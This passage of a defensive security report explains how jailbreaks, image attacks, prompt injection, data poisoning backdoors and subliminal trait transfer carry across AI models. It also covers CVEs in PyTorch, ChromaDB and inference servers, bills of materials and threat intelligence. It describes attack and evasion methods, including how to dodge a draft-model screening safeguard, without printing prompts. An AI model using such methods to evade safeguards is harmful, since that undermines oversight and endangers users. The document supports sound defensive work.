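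Even the separate rates need careful interpretation. LLM-Adaptive never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max with the standard requests, but it succeeded 74% of the time when Xu and colleagues wrote new requests to check whether newer models had merely seen the standard ones in training. ReNeLLM's success rate on the same model rose from 0% to 66%. Across all the models they tested, Xu and colleagues conclude that exposure to the benchmark can't fully explain why newer models do better, but the zeros for Qwen2.5-Max did not show that it was immune. The paper's tables also disagree in places. One gives a success rate of 79.5% for a method called PAIR on a Mistral model, and another gives 96% for what appears to be the same test.

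### Which suffixes carry over

Of the predictors Ball and colleagues tested, the push away from refusal described earlier best predicted whether nonsense suffixes would transfer. For suffixes taken from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other predictors at their averages. That would raise a 10% chance of success to about 30%. Together, the predictors explained about 35% of the variation in success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but only 4% from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

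To test whether the push causes success, the researchers generated new suffixes for Llama 3.2 while favouring a larger push. Average success across 20 requests to the same model rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% at the strongest settings. The push therefore seems to have some effect, though nearly all the attempts still failed. A developer with access to her model's internals could use the push to decide which suffixes to test first, but should not use it to rule any out.

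### Large and small language models

A model's size is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak will work on it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks succeeded in about 62% of attempts on average against DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest models whose size is public, compared with 42% against Llama 3 8B. The lowest averages were 17% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 23% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues attribute these low rates to safety training, including training to reason about a request before answering it. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the training while holding everything else fixed, and both companies keep many details of their models private.

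*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the same family, which removes some of the other differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B was safer than the 8B version, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.04). There was no significant difference between the 14B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. A jailbreak recorded against a company's large model is therefore worth testing on its small one, and vice versa.

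### Human languages

Atil and colleagues mainly studied whether jailbreaks work in different human languages. They tested six models in ten languages, using the same 200 harmful requests as Xu and colleagues and 520 from another set. One attack was a prompt other researchers had optimised for GPT-4o, so the experiment also tested transfer between models. The table shows how often this prompt produced an unsafe answer to the 200 requests in five of the languages.

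| Model | English | Spanish | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 7.5% | 5% | 82% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 14.5% | 44% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 96.5% | 91% | 85.5% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 98.5% | 94.5% | 88% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 94% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 23.5% | 92% | 87.5% | 81.5% |

In English, the prompt worked far better on four other models than on GPT-4o, the model it was made for. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime, or the other four may have been easier to jailbreak. Either way, the developers of those four models would have been wrong to dismiss the record just because it named GPT-4o.

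Atil and colleagues report that models tend to be safest in languages with plenty of training data, such as English, but that these languages become relatively more vulnerable when a jailbreak is used. For this prompt, however, the table shows this reversal only in the three smallest models. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable in Bengali than in English, and Llama 3.1 70B was more vulnerable in Turkish, Bengali and Telugu.

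Some of the apparent safety in Telugu may also reflect a lack of fluency. The judge could label an answer safe, unsafe or invalid, and only unsafe answers count in these rates, so a garbled answer lowers the rate just as a refusal does. The rates without a jailbreak also differ between languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 50% of the Telugu requests without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak prompt added only 10 percentage points, compared with 88.5 in English.

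The other attack in the study rewrites requests as logical formulas. When the researchers replaced some words in the formulas with synonyms, the success rate changed a great deal in most cases, although the logic stayed the same. A translated jailbreak is therefore best treated as a new artifact. If the invoice model handles invoices in Bengali, its developer has to test in Bengali, because a low success rate in English may be weak evidence of the rate in Bengali.

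### Models that read images

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Developers often build one from three parts: a vision network that turns images into numbers, a language model, and a small connector that converts the vision network's output into a form the language model can use. The invoice model could well be of this kind.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to find images that would jailbreak one vision-language model and also work on others. They used more than 40 models with open weights, 18 of which they had built themselves. The images always jailbroke the model they were computed on, for many different harmful requests, but had almost no effect on other models. The result was the same whether or not the two models shared a vision network or language model,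 and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training.

They then computed each image to work on eight models at once, an approach that had improved transfer in earlier research on other kinds of model. Each image jailbroke all eight but again failed on every model outside the group.

Next, they looked for transfer between very close relatives, using a score for how harmful and helpful the answers were. Some results were partly successful:

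- When two models started out identical and one was trained on additional data, the image raised the target's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the source model was about 87.5%.
- When the target was the source model itself after three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% for a harmless image.
- When two models started out identical but one had its connector trained separately first, the image didn't transfer at all.

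The researchers got strong transfer only by computing an image on eight close relatives of the target, and even this failed on the model whose connector had been trained separately. When a company publishes many versions of one model, each version gives attackers another close relative of the one in its product. If the invoice developer has built on a public vision-language model with many published variants, she should test her system against image jailbreaks computed on those variants.

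Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out transferable image jailbreaks. They tested only images computed from the models' gradients, and only models with open weights. They also mention other researchers who report some transfer under different conditions. Newer models trained on images and text together from the start may behave differently from models assembled from separate parts. Still, the failure of such a thorough search is good evidence that transferable image jailbreaks are hard to find.

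### Why text carries over and pixels often don't

These results seem odd at first. Pixel attacks transfer between image classifiers and text attacks transfer between language models, so one might expect a model that combines image and text processing to be vulnerable to both.

Gupta and colleagues' explanation, described earlier, is that words mean the same thing across language models, while each vision-language model turns pictures into internal numbers in its own way. Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Adversarial images did not transfer better between models that shared a vision network, which suggests that the mismatch arises later, where the connector passes the picture to the language model. Training the connector differently was enough to stop transfer between models that had started out identical. Classifiers map pixels directly to labels without a connector,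 and those trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same patterns.

Another possible explanation, though probably not a complete one, is that images give an attacker too many values to adjust. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, while a suffix is a short sequence of pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The computation may therefore find a pattern that exploits the quirks of a single model. If that were the only problem, computing an image on eight models at once should have helped, because the image would have had to rely on something they had in common. Images for classifiers also have just as many pixels, and they transfer.

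The two tasks also differ in difficulty. An attacker fools a classifier by getting it to choose any wrong label, while the jailbreak images had to make a model write useful answers to a range of harmful requests. A harder task may leave fewer solutions that work on two models, though none of these studies tested this directly.

All three explanations concern pixel patterns, not readable text in a picture. The invoice developer should therefore test her model against printed instructions from any source and, among pixel patterns, prioritize those from models that share its lineage.

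### From chatbots to agents

Developers can't simply apply a jailbreak rate measured on a chatbot to an agent, even if both use the same language model. A chatbot jailbreak succeeds when the model writes forbidden text, but prompt injection against an agent causes harm only if the model follows the hidden instruction, one of its tools can carry it out, and no other control stops it.

Suppose three companies use the same model in their products, and an instruction hidden on an invoice makes the model try to pay a criminal in 40% of attempts. The first company lets its agent pay automatically, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The second asks an employee to approve each payment, and employees catch nine out of ten false ones, so the attack succeeds 4% of the time. The third company's product can't make payments, so the attack fails. A record of the attack would have to list the agent's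 tools and approvals, as well as the model, before another developer could use the success rate.

Chatbot tests give one reason for concern about agents. On o1-mini, ten of the 13 attack methods that Xu and colleagues tested each succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts, but ActorBreaker, which works gradually over several turns, succeeded in 53%. They suggest that safety training relies mostly on short exchanges and so prepares a model poorly for long ones. An agent working on a long task builds up a long history of messages and documents, so it may have the same weakness, but this has to be tested on the agent.

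### Small models that screen prompts for larger ones

Defenders can also use transfer. Atil and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe answers, using only Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain harmful requests. On jailbroken answers from all six models, the best versions caught 89% to 99% of the unsafe ones. On the other five models' answers to plain requests, it still caught 89%, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Part of that drop is expected, because unsafe answers to plain requests are rarer, so false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags.

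Cai and colleagues use transfer more directly, by trying each prompt on a small model before the large one sees it. Existing guards either read only the prompt, which is fast but misses many attacks, or wait for the large model's answer and read that too, which is slow. Their safeguard works as follows:

1. A small "draft model" writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. A safety classifier reads the prompt with each draft and labels the draft safe or unsafe. Refusals by the draft model also count as warning signs.
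3. If more than 15% of the drafts are flagged, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the request.
4. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the large model, whose answer needs no further check.

The idea is based on a test in which Cai and colleagues gave six small models, with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters, about 30,000 jailbreak prompts developed on three larger models, including Llama 3 70B. The rate of unsafe answers varied widely, but the small models almost never gave unsafe answers to ordinary prompts and often gave at least some to the jailbreaks. The safeguard needs only this difference, so it can work even if jailbreaks don't always transfer.

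The jailbreak may account for only part of what the researchers call transfer. The smallest draft models have had little or no training in refusing requests, so they might continue a harmful request even without a jailbreak. To show that the jailbreak itself carried over, the researchers would have to compare these results with results for the same harmful requests in plain form. The distinction hardly matters for a safeguard, since a plain harmful request should also raise an alarm.

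The researchers also report that asking for more drafts barely raised the transfer rate. This is expected because they averaged over the drafts. If each draft has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the average is about 20% with five drafts or 35. More drafts mainly make the estimate steadier.

Compared with a guard that reads only the prompt, the safeguard reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32%. Most of the gain came from computed nonsense suffixes, where the reduction was 57%, compared with less than 8% for AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts. Compared with the guard that also reads the large model's answer, the average reduction was 17%, but the standard deviation was 45%, and the safeguard did worse in some combinations.

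The gain in speed was clearer. The safeguard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to detect an attack, while the large model took up to 334 seconds to answer in one case. That figure comes from running a 72-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor, so a company with faster equipment would save less time. Existing guards and the new safeguard both let through about 98% of ordinary prompts, but these were everyday writing, reasoning and knowledge questions. A fairer test would include legitimate questions about medicine or computer security, which are more likely to make a careless small model draft an unsafe answer.

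Cai and colleagues argue that even one unsafe draft in 20 is a sign of an attack, but the safeguard requires four in the setting they tested. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of being flagged, the safeguard catches the prompt about 89% of the time. If the chance is 10%, that falls to about 13%. A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but also refuse more ordinary requests.

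An attacker who knows about the safeguard could look for prompts that work on the large model but draw only harmless drafts from the small one. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models split text into different pieces. That may make a computed suffix harder to design, but it is less of an obstacle to an attack that relies on the large model's greater ability. A large model may understand a cipher that a model with 125 million parameters can't read, and if the small model replies with gibberish, the classifier won't find anything unsafe. In Xu and colleagues' tests, only 4% of finished cipher prompts worked on other models. Low transfer protects a developer from attacks made on other models, but it would also prevent a safeguard that relies on transfer from detecting such prompts.

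## Flaws in shared software, model files and training data

An attack sometimes works on two models because they respond to the same input in similar ways. Models can also share a flaw because their developers used the same component. The invoice model and a speech recogniser may have different modalities, architectures and training data but load their weights with the same library. If that library can run code hidden in a model file, both products have the flaw. Testing the models with jailbreaks or altered images would not reveal it, because the flaw is in the library. To find it, the developers have to know which components their systems contain and how they use them.

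### PyTorch: a flaw in loading model files

PyTorch is a software library that developers use to build, train and run most kinds of neural networks. A downloaded model is usually a file of weights, which PyTorch's torch.load function turns back into objects in memory, a step called deserialization. PyTorch's traditional file format relies on pickle, a Python tool that can run code while it rebuilds the objects, so a malicious file can take over the computer that opens it. To prevent this, torch.load has a weights_only setting, which is meant to admit only weights and a few harmless kinds of data.

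CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in that safeguard. NIST's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected. A system is exposed if it runs one of those versions and uses torch.load, with the setting switched on, to open a file that an attacker could have supplied or altered. Upgrading to version 2.6.0 fixes the flaw, which Ji'an Zhou discovered. The advisory, reprinted in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, notes that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe. Developers who had followed the official advice were therefore still exposed to malicious files, as were those who had switched the setting off.

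The flaw can affect any type of model, and the risk depends far more on where the files come from. A company that opens only weights it trained itself is at little risk unless somebody tampers with them. The risk is higher for a service that runs models uploaded by its customers, because it routinely opens files from strangers. An attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted chatbot can't exploit the flaw.

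GitHub, which assigned the identifier, gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The CVE Program's record, *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), includes an assessment that CISA made on the day of publication, 18 April 2025. CISA rated the possible impact as total and found that attackers could automate the attack, but noted no exploitation so far. Docker also shows a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which gives about a 0.2% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A flaw can have a high severity score and a low chance of exploitation because the score doesn't measure risk.

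### ChromaDB: a flaw in a database server

ChromaDB is an open-source vector database. It stores documents together with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the documents' meaning. An application can use the embeddings to find passages related to a question and give them to a language model. The invoice product might use ChromaDB to look up earlier invoices from the same supplier.

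CVE-2026-45829 lets an attacker run code on a ChromaDB server without logging in. NIST's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 and later of the ChromaDB Python project as affected. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) traces the flaw to two mistakes: the server loaded an embedding model chosen by the sender of a request, including any code that came with the model, and it checked the sender's credentials only afterwards.

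A system is exposed if it runs ChromaDB's Python server and an attacker can reach that server over a network. ChromaDB's other server, written in Rust, does not have this flaw, so one company can be exposed while another running the same version of ChromaDB is not. Tonglet found that 73% of the ChromaDB installations he could locate on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later. The share open to attack is probably lower, since some of them presumably use the Rust server.

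Tonglet's employer, the AI security firm HiddenLayer, published the flaw on 18 May 2026, when no fix was available. It had first written to ChromaDB 90 days earlier, on 17 February. It tried other addresses a week later, approached ChromaDB through IT-ISAC in March and made a last attempt in April. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) still listed no solution in mid-June. At the end of that month, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gave 1.5.9 as the last affected version but named no fixed one. The next version is not necessarily safe, because "last affected" may only mean the newest release when the entry was written.

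Because there is no patch, Tonglet recommends using the Rust server or letting only trusted machines connect to the Python one. But the Rust server has a different flaw. In June, HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) described CVE-2026-8828, which lets a logged-in user read and change other customers' data if she has the identifier of their collection. The Python code has the same flaw, listed as CVE-2026-45830, which goes back to version 0.4.17 according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026). A developer who moved to the Rust server in May to avoid the first flaw would still have been exposed to this one, and could have missed it by not reading later advisories.

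As with PyTorch, developers are exposed if they use the software, whatever kind of model they build. A chatbot that searches company documents and a tool that finds similar photographs could both store their embeddings in ChromaDB and be exposed through it. An image classifier that only outputs a label usually doesn't need such a database.

### A flaw that spread through copied code

An inference server is software that runs a trained model and passes it users' requests. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly the same flaw in several of these servers. Each used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and passed incoming messages to pickle without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run code on the server. The table shows how each project responded, according to Oligo Security.

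| Inference software | Identifier and date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050, October 2024 | Replaced pickle with a format based on JSON, which holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165, May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254, May 2025 | Added a check that messages are authentic |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455, June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
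| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None at the time | No fix |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's server borrowed from both. For the other projects, Oligo Security's evidence is very similar code, which could also come from programmers independently choosing the same convenient function. The company sells software that detects such flaws, so it has a reason to make the problem sound large. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ, and only some connections clearly belonged to inference servers. The flaws themselves are real, since four of the projects patched them.

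Under CVE rules, products with the same faulty code share an identifier. That doesn't fit this case well, because a project that has copied a file edits and repairs its own version. Here, four projects got separate identifiers and two got none. A company running SGLang would have found nothing by searching CVE records for SGLang, and the vLLM record would have seemed irrelevant. The company could have found the flaw by searching its own code for the unsafe function, so it is worth sharing a description of the faulty pattern as well as a list of products.

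The four repairs also leave users with different things to check. Users who still run vLLM's old engine may be exposed even after upgrading, because the fix changed the default. NVIDIA's repair works only if the key that authenticates messages stays secret, whereas the two projects that stopped using pickle for these messages removed the dangerous step.

CERT/CC later reported more unsafe uses of pickle in SGLang, which runs both language models and multimodal ones. These were in its multimodal generation module and another part of the software, and version 0.5.10 fixed them. A further CERT/CC notice describes a separate flaw in the multimodal module, CVE-2026-7301. At the time, there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied. Neither notice shows that the code came from another project. A flaw in the multimodal module may expose a company that uses SGLang to generate images but not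 one that serves only text, which may not be running the module at all.

### Bills of materials

A developer needs to know what her product contains to act on any of these advisories. A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions, including the components that other components depend on. A bill of materials for models adds the base model, its exact revision, hashes of the weight files and any later training. A bill of materials for data lists each dataset, its source, the date it was copied and any model that generated it. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for all three.

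Suppose the invoice developer has four entries in her list and receives four warnings. The first two are the real advisories, and the other two are invented.

| Entry in her list | Warning | Does it match? | What she finds next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.5.1 | CVE-2025-32434, versions below 2.6.0 | Yes | Her product opens weights from an outside contractor with torch.load | Exposed; she upgrades |
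| ChromaDB 1.5.9, Python package | CVE-2026-45829, versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | Yes | She uses it as a library inside her program and runs no server | Not exposed, as long as that stays true |
| Base model, March revision | Somebody tampered with the May revision | No | The file's hash matches the publisher's March file | Not affected by the tampering |
| Web text, January copy | The January copy contains poisoned pages | Yes | Her filters may have removed them | Unknown until she searches her filtered data |

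The list helps her find the right questions quickly, but only the first warning requires an immediate repair. The vulnerable ChromaDB code is on her disk, but it is in an unreachable code path, so nothing an attacker sends can make it run.

Real products have the same problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) marks four packages of the company's AI operating system as not affected by the ChromaDB server flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, on a related flaw, gives the likely reason. Red Hat's AI products include a vulnerable version of ChromaDB but do not run its Python server by default, and the operating system uses it only as a library. A customer who starts the Python server would have to reassess the risk.

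Chainguard's *CGA-3777-46p6-w287* (2026) shows how long such a judgement can take. Chainguard, which builds and maintains packages of open-source software, published this advisory on 25 August about another ChromaDB flaw, CVE-2026-45831. One match was Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, which contained ChromaDB 1.5.9. The inventory was correct, but OSV records that the match's status changed to false positive on 31 August, six days later.

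Version numbers can also mislead, because Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, sometimes repairs an old release of a package without moving to a new one. Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* lists PyTorch 1.7.1 as repaired in one edition of Debian and 1.13.1 as still vulnerable in the next, where Debian considers the issue minor. A tool that checks only whether the number is below 2.6.0 would flag both as vulnerable. The repaired package's full version number ends in "deb11u1", so a bill of materials should keep the full number and record who built the package.

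Databases can also introduce errors. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) correctly ends the range of affected versions at 2.6.0, but its list of individual affected releases is wrong. The list omits 2.5.1, the version named in the description, and includes the seventh to ninth test releases of 2.6.0, although the seventh already had the fix according to Debian's notes. A tool that used only the list would miss the first row of the invoice developer's table.

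Some shared flaws can't be traced through a bill of materials. The file SGLang copied from vLLM is part of SGLang, so a list of SGLang's components wouldn't mention vLLM. If the invoice developer sends some of her work to another company's hosted model, her list can name that service but not the inference server behind it. She has to rely on that company to recognize that an advisory applies to its server and install the patch.

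### Poisoned documents and model size

Many developers also collect training text from the same public websites, so an attacker who plants documents there may affect several models that share no weights or software. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a flaw that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger such as an unusual phrase.

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of it. If that were the right measure, large models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by pretraining language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training text grew with the model, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the pieces into which a language model splits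 text), following a common rule for making good use of computing power.

The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes. About 250 had much the same effect on every model, although the largest was trained on far more clean text. In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and where in training the poisoned documents appeared. They also found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for further training.

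If each poisoned document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest. Suppose a report on the smallest model gave only the percentage. A developer with 260 billion tokens who applied that percentage to her own data would conclude that an attacker needed almost 11,000 documents, 43 times the actual number. Poisoning reports should therefore give the number of documents as well as their share of the data, and a developer should not dismiss a report because her model is larger than the one it describes.

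Filtering is still useful despite this finding. If the invoice developer's filters remove nine out of ten poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. Removing near-duplicates may help more, since an attacker who has to write hundreds of documents will be tempted to reuse the same text. Adding clean data, however, is a much weaker defence than it seemed.

The result may not hold for other flaws or models. The backdoor in the main pretraining experiments made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a subtler flaw might take more documents. Many current language models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and many small ones are trained on much more text than the rule prescribes. The experiments also covered only language models, so the figure of 250 documents can't be used to estimate how many poisoned images would corrupt an image classifier.

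Even a precise report is hard to apply when a developer doesn't know what her model was trained on. A developer who did her own pretraining can search her data for the poisoned documents if the report gives their text or hashes and the dates they were online. A developer who downloaded a base model usually can't, because few publishers release their training data. She can only test her model with the trigger, if the report includes it.

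### When further training leaves a flaw in place

A developer who builds on a poisoned base model may inherit its backdoor without handling the poisoned data. Whether the backdoor survives the developer's own training depends mainly on whether that training changes the model's response to the trigger.

A very simple model shows why a backdoor can persist. Suppose a program scores an input by adding up weights for the features it contains, and one weight, *w*, belongs to the trigger phrase. During training, each example changes *w* by

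−η × error × *x*,

where η is a small step size and *x* is 1 if the example contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. If the trigger never appears in the new examples, *x* is always 0 and *w* never changes. The program can get much better at its new task and keep the backdoor intact.

Developers often also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, but this removes them very slowly. With a step size of 0.00001 and a shrinking rate of 0.1, both common choices, each step reduces *w* by a millionth of its value, so 99% of it remains after 10,000 steps.

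In a real neural network, the response to a trigger depends on weights that the model also uses for other things, so new training can accidentally weaken a backdoor. Long training on very different data is more likely to do this than brief training to change the model's tone. The soft prompts that kept working across Gupta and colleagues' further-trained Llama models are indirect evidence that planted flaws can also survive further training.

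Further training works best against a backdoor when it includes the trigger with correct answers, because *x* is then 1 and the error pushes *w* back. The developer has to know the trigger to do this, so a shared report that includes it is much more useful than a general warning about the base model. She can add the trigger to a few hundred ordinary examples and test whether the model still reacts to it. She should also test variations of the trigger, because the model may have learned to ignore only the exact phrase she used.

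A hash can identify only unaltered copies of a file. If somebody publishes the hash of a poisoned weight file, anyone who downloaded that file can recognise it. But a single step of further training changes the hash, and so does converting the weights to a lower-precision number format. The backdoor may survive both, so the bill of materials has to name the parent model as well as the file in use.

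### Training on another model's answers

Flaws can also pass from one model to another through generated data. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, usually after checking the text for harmful content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the student picks up a trait of the teacher from text that seems unrelated to that trait.

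*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which the researchers told the teacher to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers didn't mention cats, but after training on them, the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and even began answers with cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model.

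The effect depended on a shared base model. When the teacher and the student came from different base models, the trait generally did not pass between them. A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount δ. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's output, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

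δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η|*J*δ|²,

which can never be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student in the teacher's general direction or leaves it where it was. If the student starts from different weights, δ no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the guarantee disappears. The calculation covers only small changes, so it explains why the effect is possible but not how strong it will be.

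Checking generated data for bad content may not be enough if the data came from a model with the same base as the developer's own. Suppose a developer learns that a model used to generate public training data has a planted flaw. If her model has the same base as that one, she has reason to discard the data even when it looks harmless. Otherwise, she can concentrate on the data's content, which could still cause bad behavior in any model trained on it.

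It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of further training that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, developers who train all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. The paper focuses on models with open weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its further-training service works. A fondness for cats is also very different from a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the experiments don't show that planted flaws spread as easily.

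The main obstacle to using this information is that a company may sell a model under its own name without saying which base model it started from or which model generated its training data. If the weights are public, outsiders can compare them with those of known base models, but for a hosted model they have to ask the supplier.

A known backdoor trigger can provide some evidence of whether two models share training data or a base model. If an odd phrase that somebody planted in one model produces the same odd behaviour in another, they very probably do, because a separately trained model is unlikely to respond that way by chance. If the phrase does nothing, the developer has learned much less, since further training may have removed the backdoor or only changed its trigger.

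## Intelligence about attackers and their methods

A list of flaws shows how someone could attack a product, and threat intelligence adds who is likely to try and what their aims, resources and methods are. Much of that intelligence can stay valid when a developer replaces its model or builds a different kind of model from the one originally reported on.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The attackers also stole victims' keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One attacker apparently searched bug reports on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies, to prepare for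 attacks on particular targets. The invoice developer can act on all of this, whatever model she uses, by keeping keys out of her app, capping spending on each key and limiting who can read her bug reports.

Most cases in AI developers' threat intelligence reports concern people who use an AI model to attack others. Developers of other general chatbots can expect similar requests, perhaps from the same people. A model that only processes invoices can't write malware, so its developer has less to learn from those requests, though the same criminals may still want the bank details of the developer's customers.

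### How long each kind of intelligence lasts

David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks what defenders know about an attacker by how much trouble blocking it causes the attacker. The table lists its levels from bottom to top, with examples from AI added.

| Level | What the attacker has to do once defenders block it | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Change a single bit of the file | Hash of a malicious model file |
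| Network addresses | Switch to another address or proxy | Server that collects leaked conversations |
| Domain names | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to become visible everywhere | Website with hidden instructions |
| Traces on networks and computers | Work out what gave the tool away and reconfigure it | Unusual header in the requests a program sends to a chatbot |
| Tools | Find or write another tool and learn to use it | Program that generates jailbreaks |
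| Methods | Learn a new way of working | Hiding instructions in documents |

How long an indicator stays useful depends on more than how hard it is for the attacker to change. An attacker may use the same address for years if nobody blocks it. Publishing an indicator can also shorten its useful life, because it shows the attacker what to change.

Bianco wrote the piece after the security firm Mandiant published a report on a Chinese hacking group. Defenders eagerly discussed its list of domain names, but he saw little discussion of its information on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. Developers who receive AI threat reports could easily make the same mistake, because they can load a list of addresses into a firewall in minutes.

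Recent cases support the bottom of the ranking. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who removed em-dashes from AI-written text before publishing it, because readers take them as a sign of AI. Evading a filter that looked for em-dashes would have taken them a few seconds per text.

The middle of the pyramid is less secure than it was in 2013. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, modified and rebuilt it until it was undetected. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write them. But rebuilding the malware didn't change how the group got in. Its methods included abusing legitimate sign-in procedures for cloud email and redirecting hotel guests'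 internet traffic, and defences against those methods still work after the malware is rebuilt.

Attackers' methods also change, but more slowly. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter to Congress in which OpenAI said that Chinese companies that copied its models had moved within about a year from extracting the models' reasoning to more complex, multi-stage processes.

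Even methods that last can be a poor guide to which attackers are dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts banned by Anthropic to the techniques in ATT&CK. The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with Anthropic's risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of its variation. The attacker with the highest possible score used 30 techniques, as did dozens of medium-risk attackers. The top-scoring attacker stood out for using software that let an AI agent carry out successive stages of the attack, and ATT&CK had no entry for this.

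### Wording and strategy in a prompt

A jailbreak's wording is roughly like a file hash, and its strategy is roughly like an attacker's method, because an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds, while disguising a harmful request as a scene in a play can still work on many models.

A jailbreak's wording differs from a malware hash in two ways. First, flipping a bit in an unused part of a file changes its hash, and the malware usually still runs, but a reworded jailbreak may stop working, as the synonym test by Atil and colleagues suggests. Changing the wording can therefore take an attacker more work than changing a hash, unless he has a program that writes and tests variants. Second, a hash almost never matches the wrong file, whereas a sentence from a famous jailbreak also appears in news articles, research papers and messages from customers asking why the chatbot refused them.

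Strategies are more like methods, but they can be hard to detect. Bianco's ideal is to recognise the attacker's behaviour directly, for example by finding in a log that somebody is reusing stolen login credentials. A request for a scene in a play is not suspicious by itself, because writers make such requests every day.

Prompt injection is easier in this respect, because the attack must have an effect outside the conversation. In the attack on the hypothetical chatbot, text from the conversation appeared in the address of an image. A defender can check for that regardless of the wording, the human language or the model, so this sign will probably stay useful longer than anything else in the report.

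### Machine-readable formats

Companies often exchange threat intelligence in a form that software can read. A common format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which describes an attack as a set of linked objects. The attack on the chatbot would need at least four:

- An indicator holds a pattern that matches traffic to the attacker's server, the date from which the pattern is valid and, if the sender wishes, an expiry date.
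- An attack pattern names the technique, prompt injection.
- A threat actor holds whatever the sender knows about the attacker's aims and resources.
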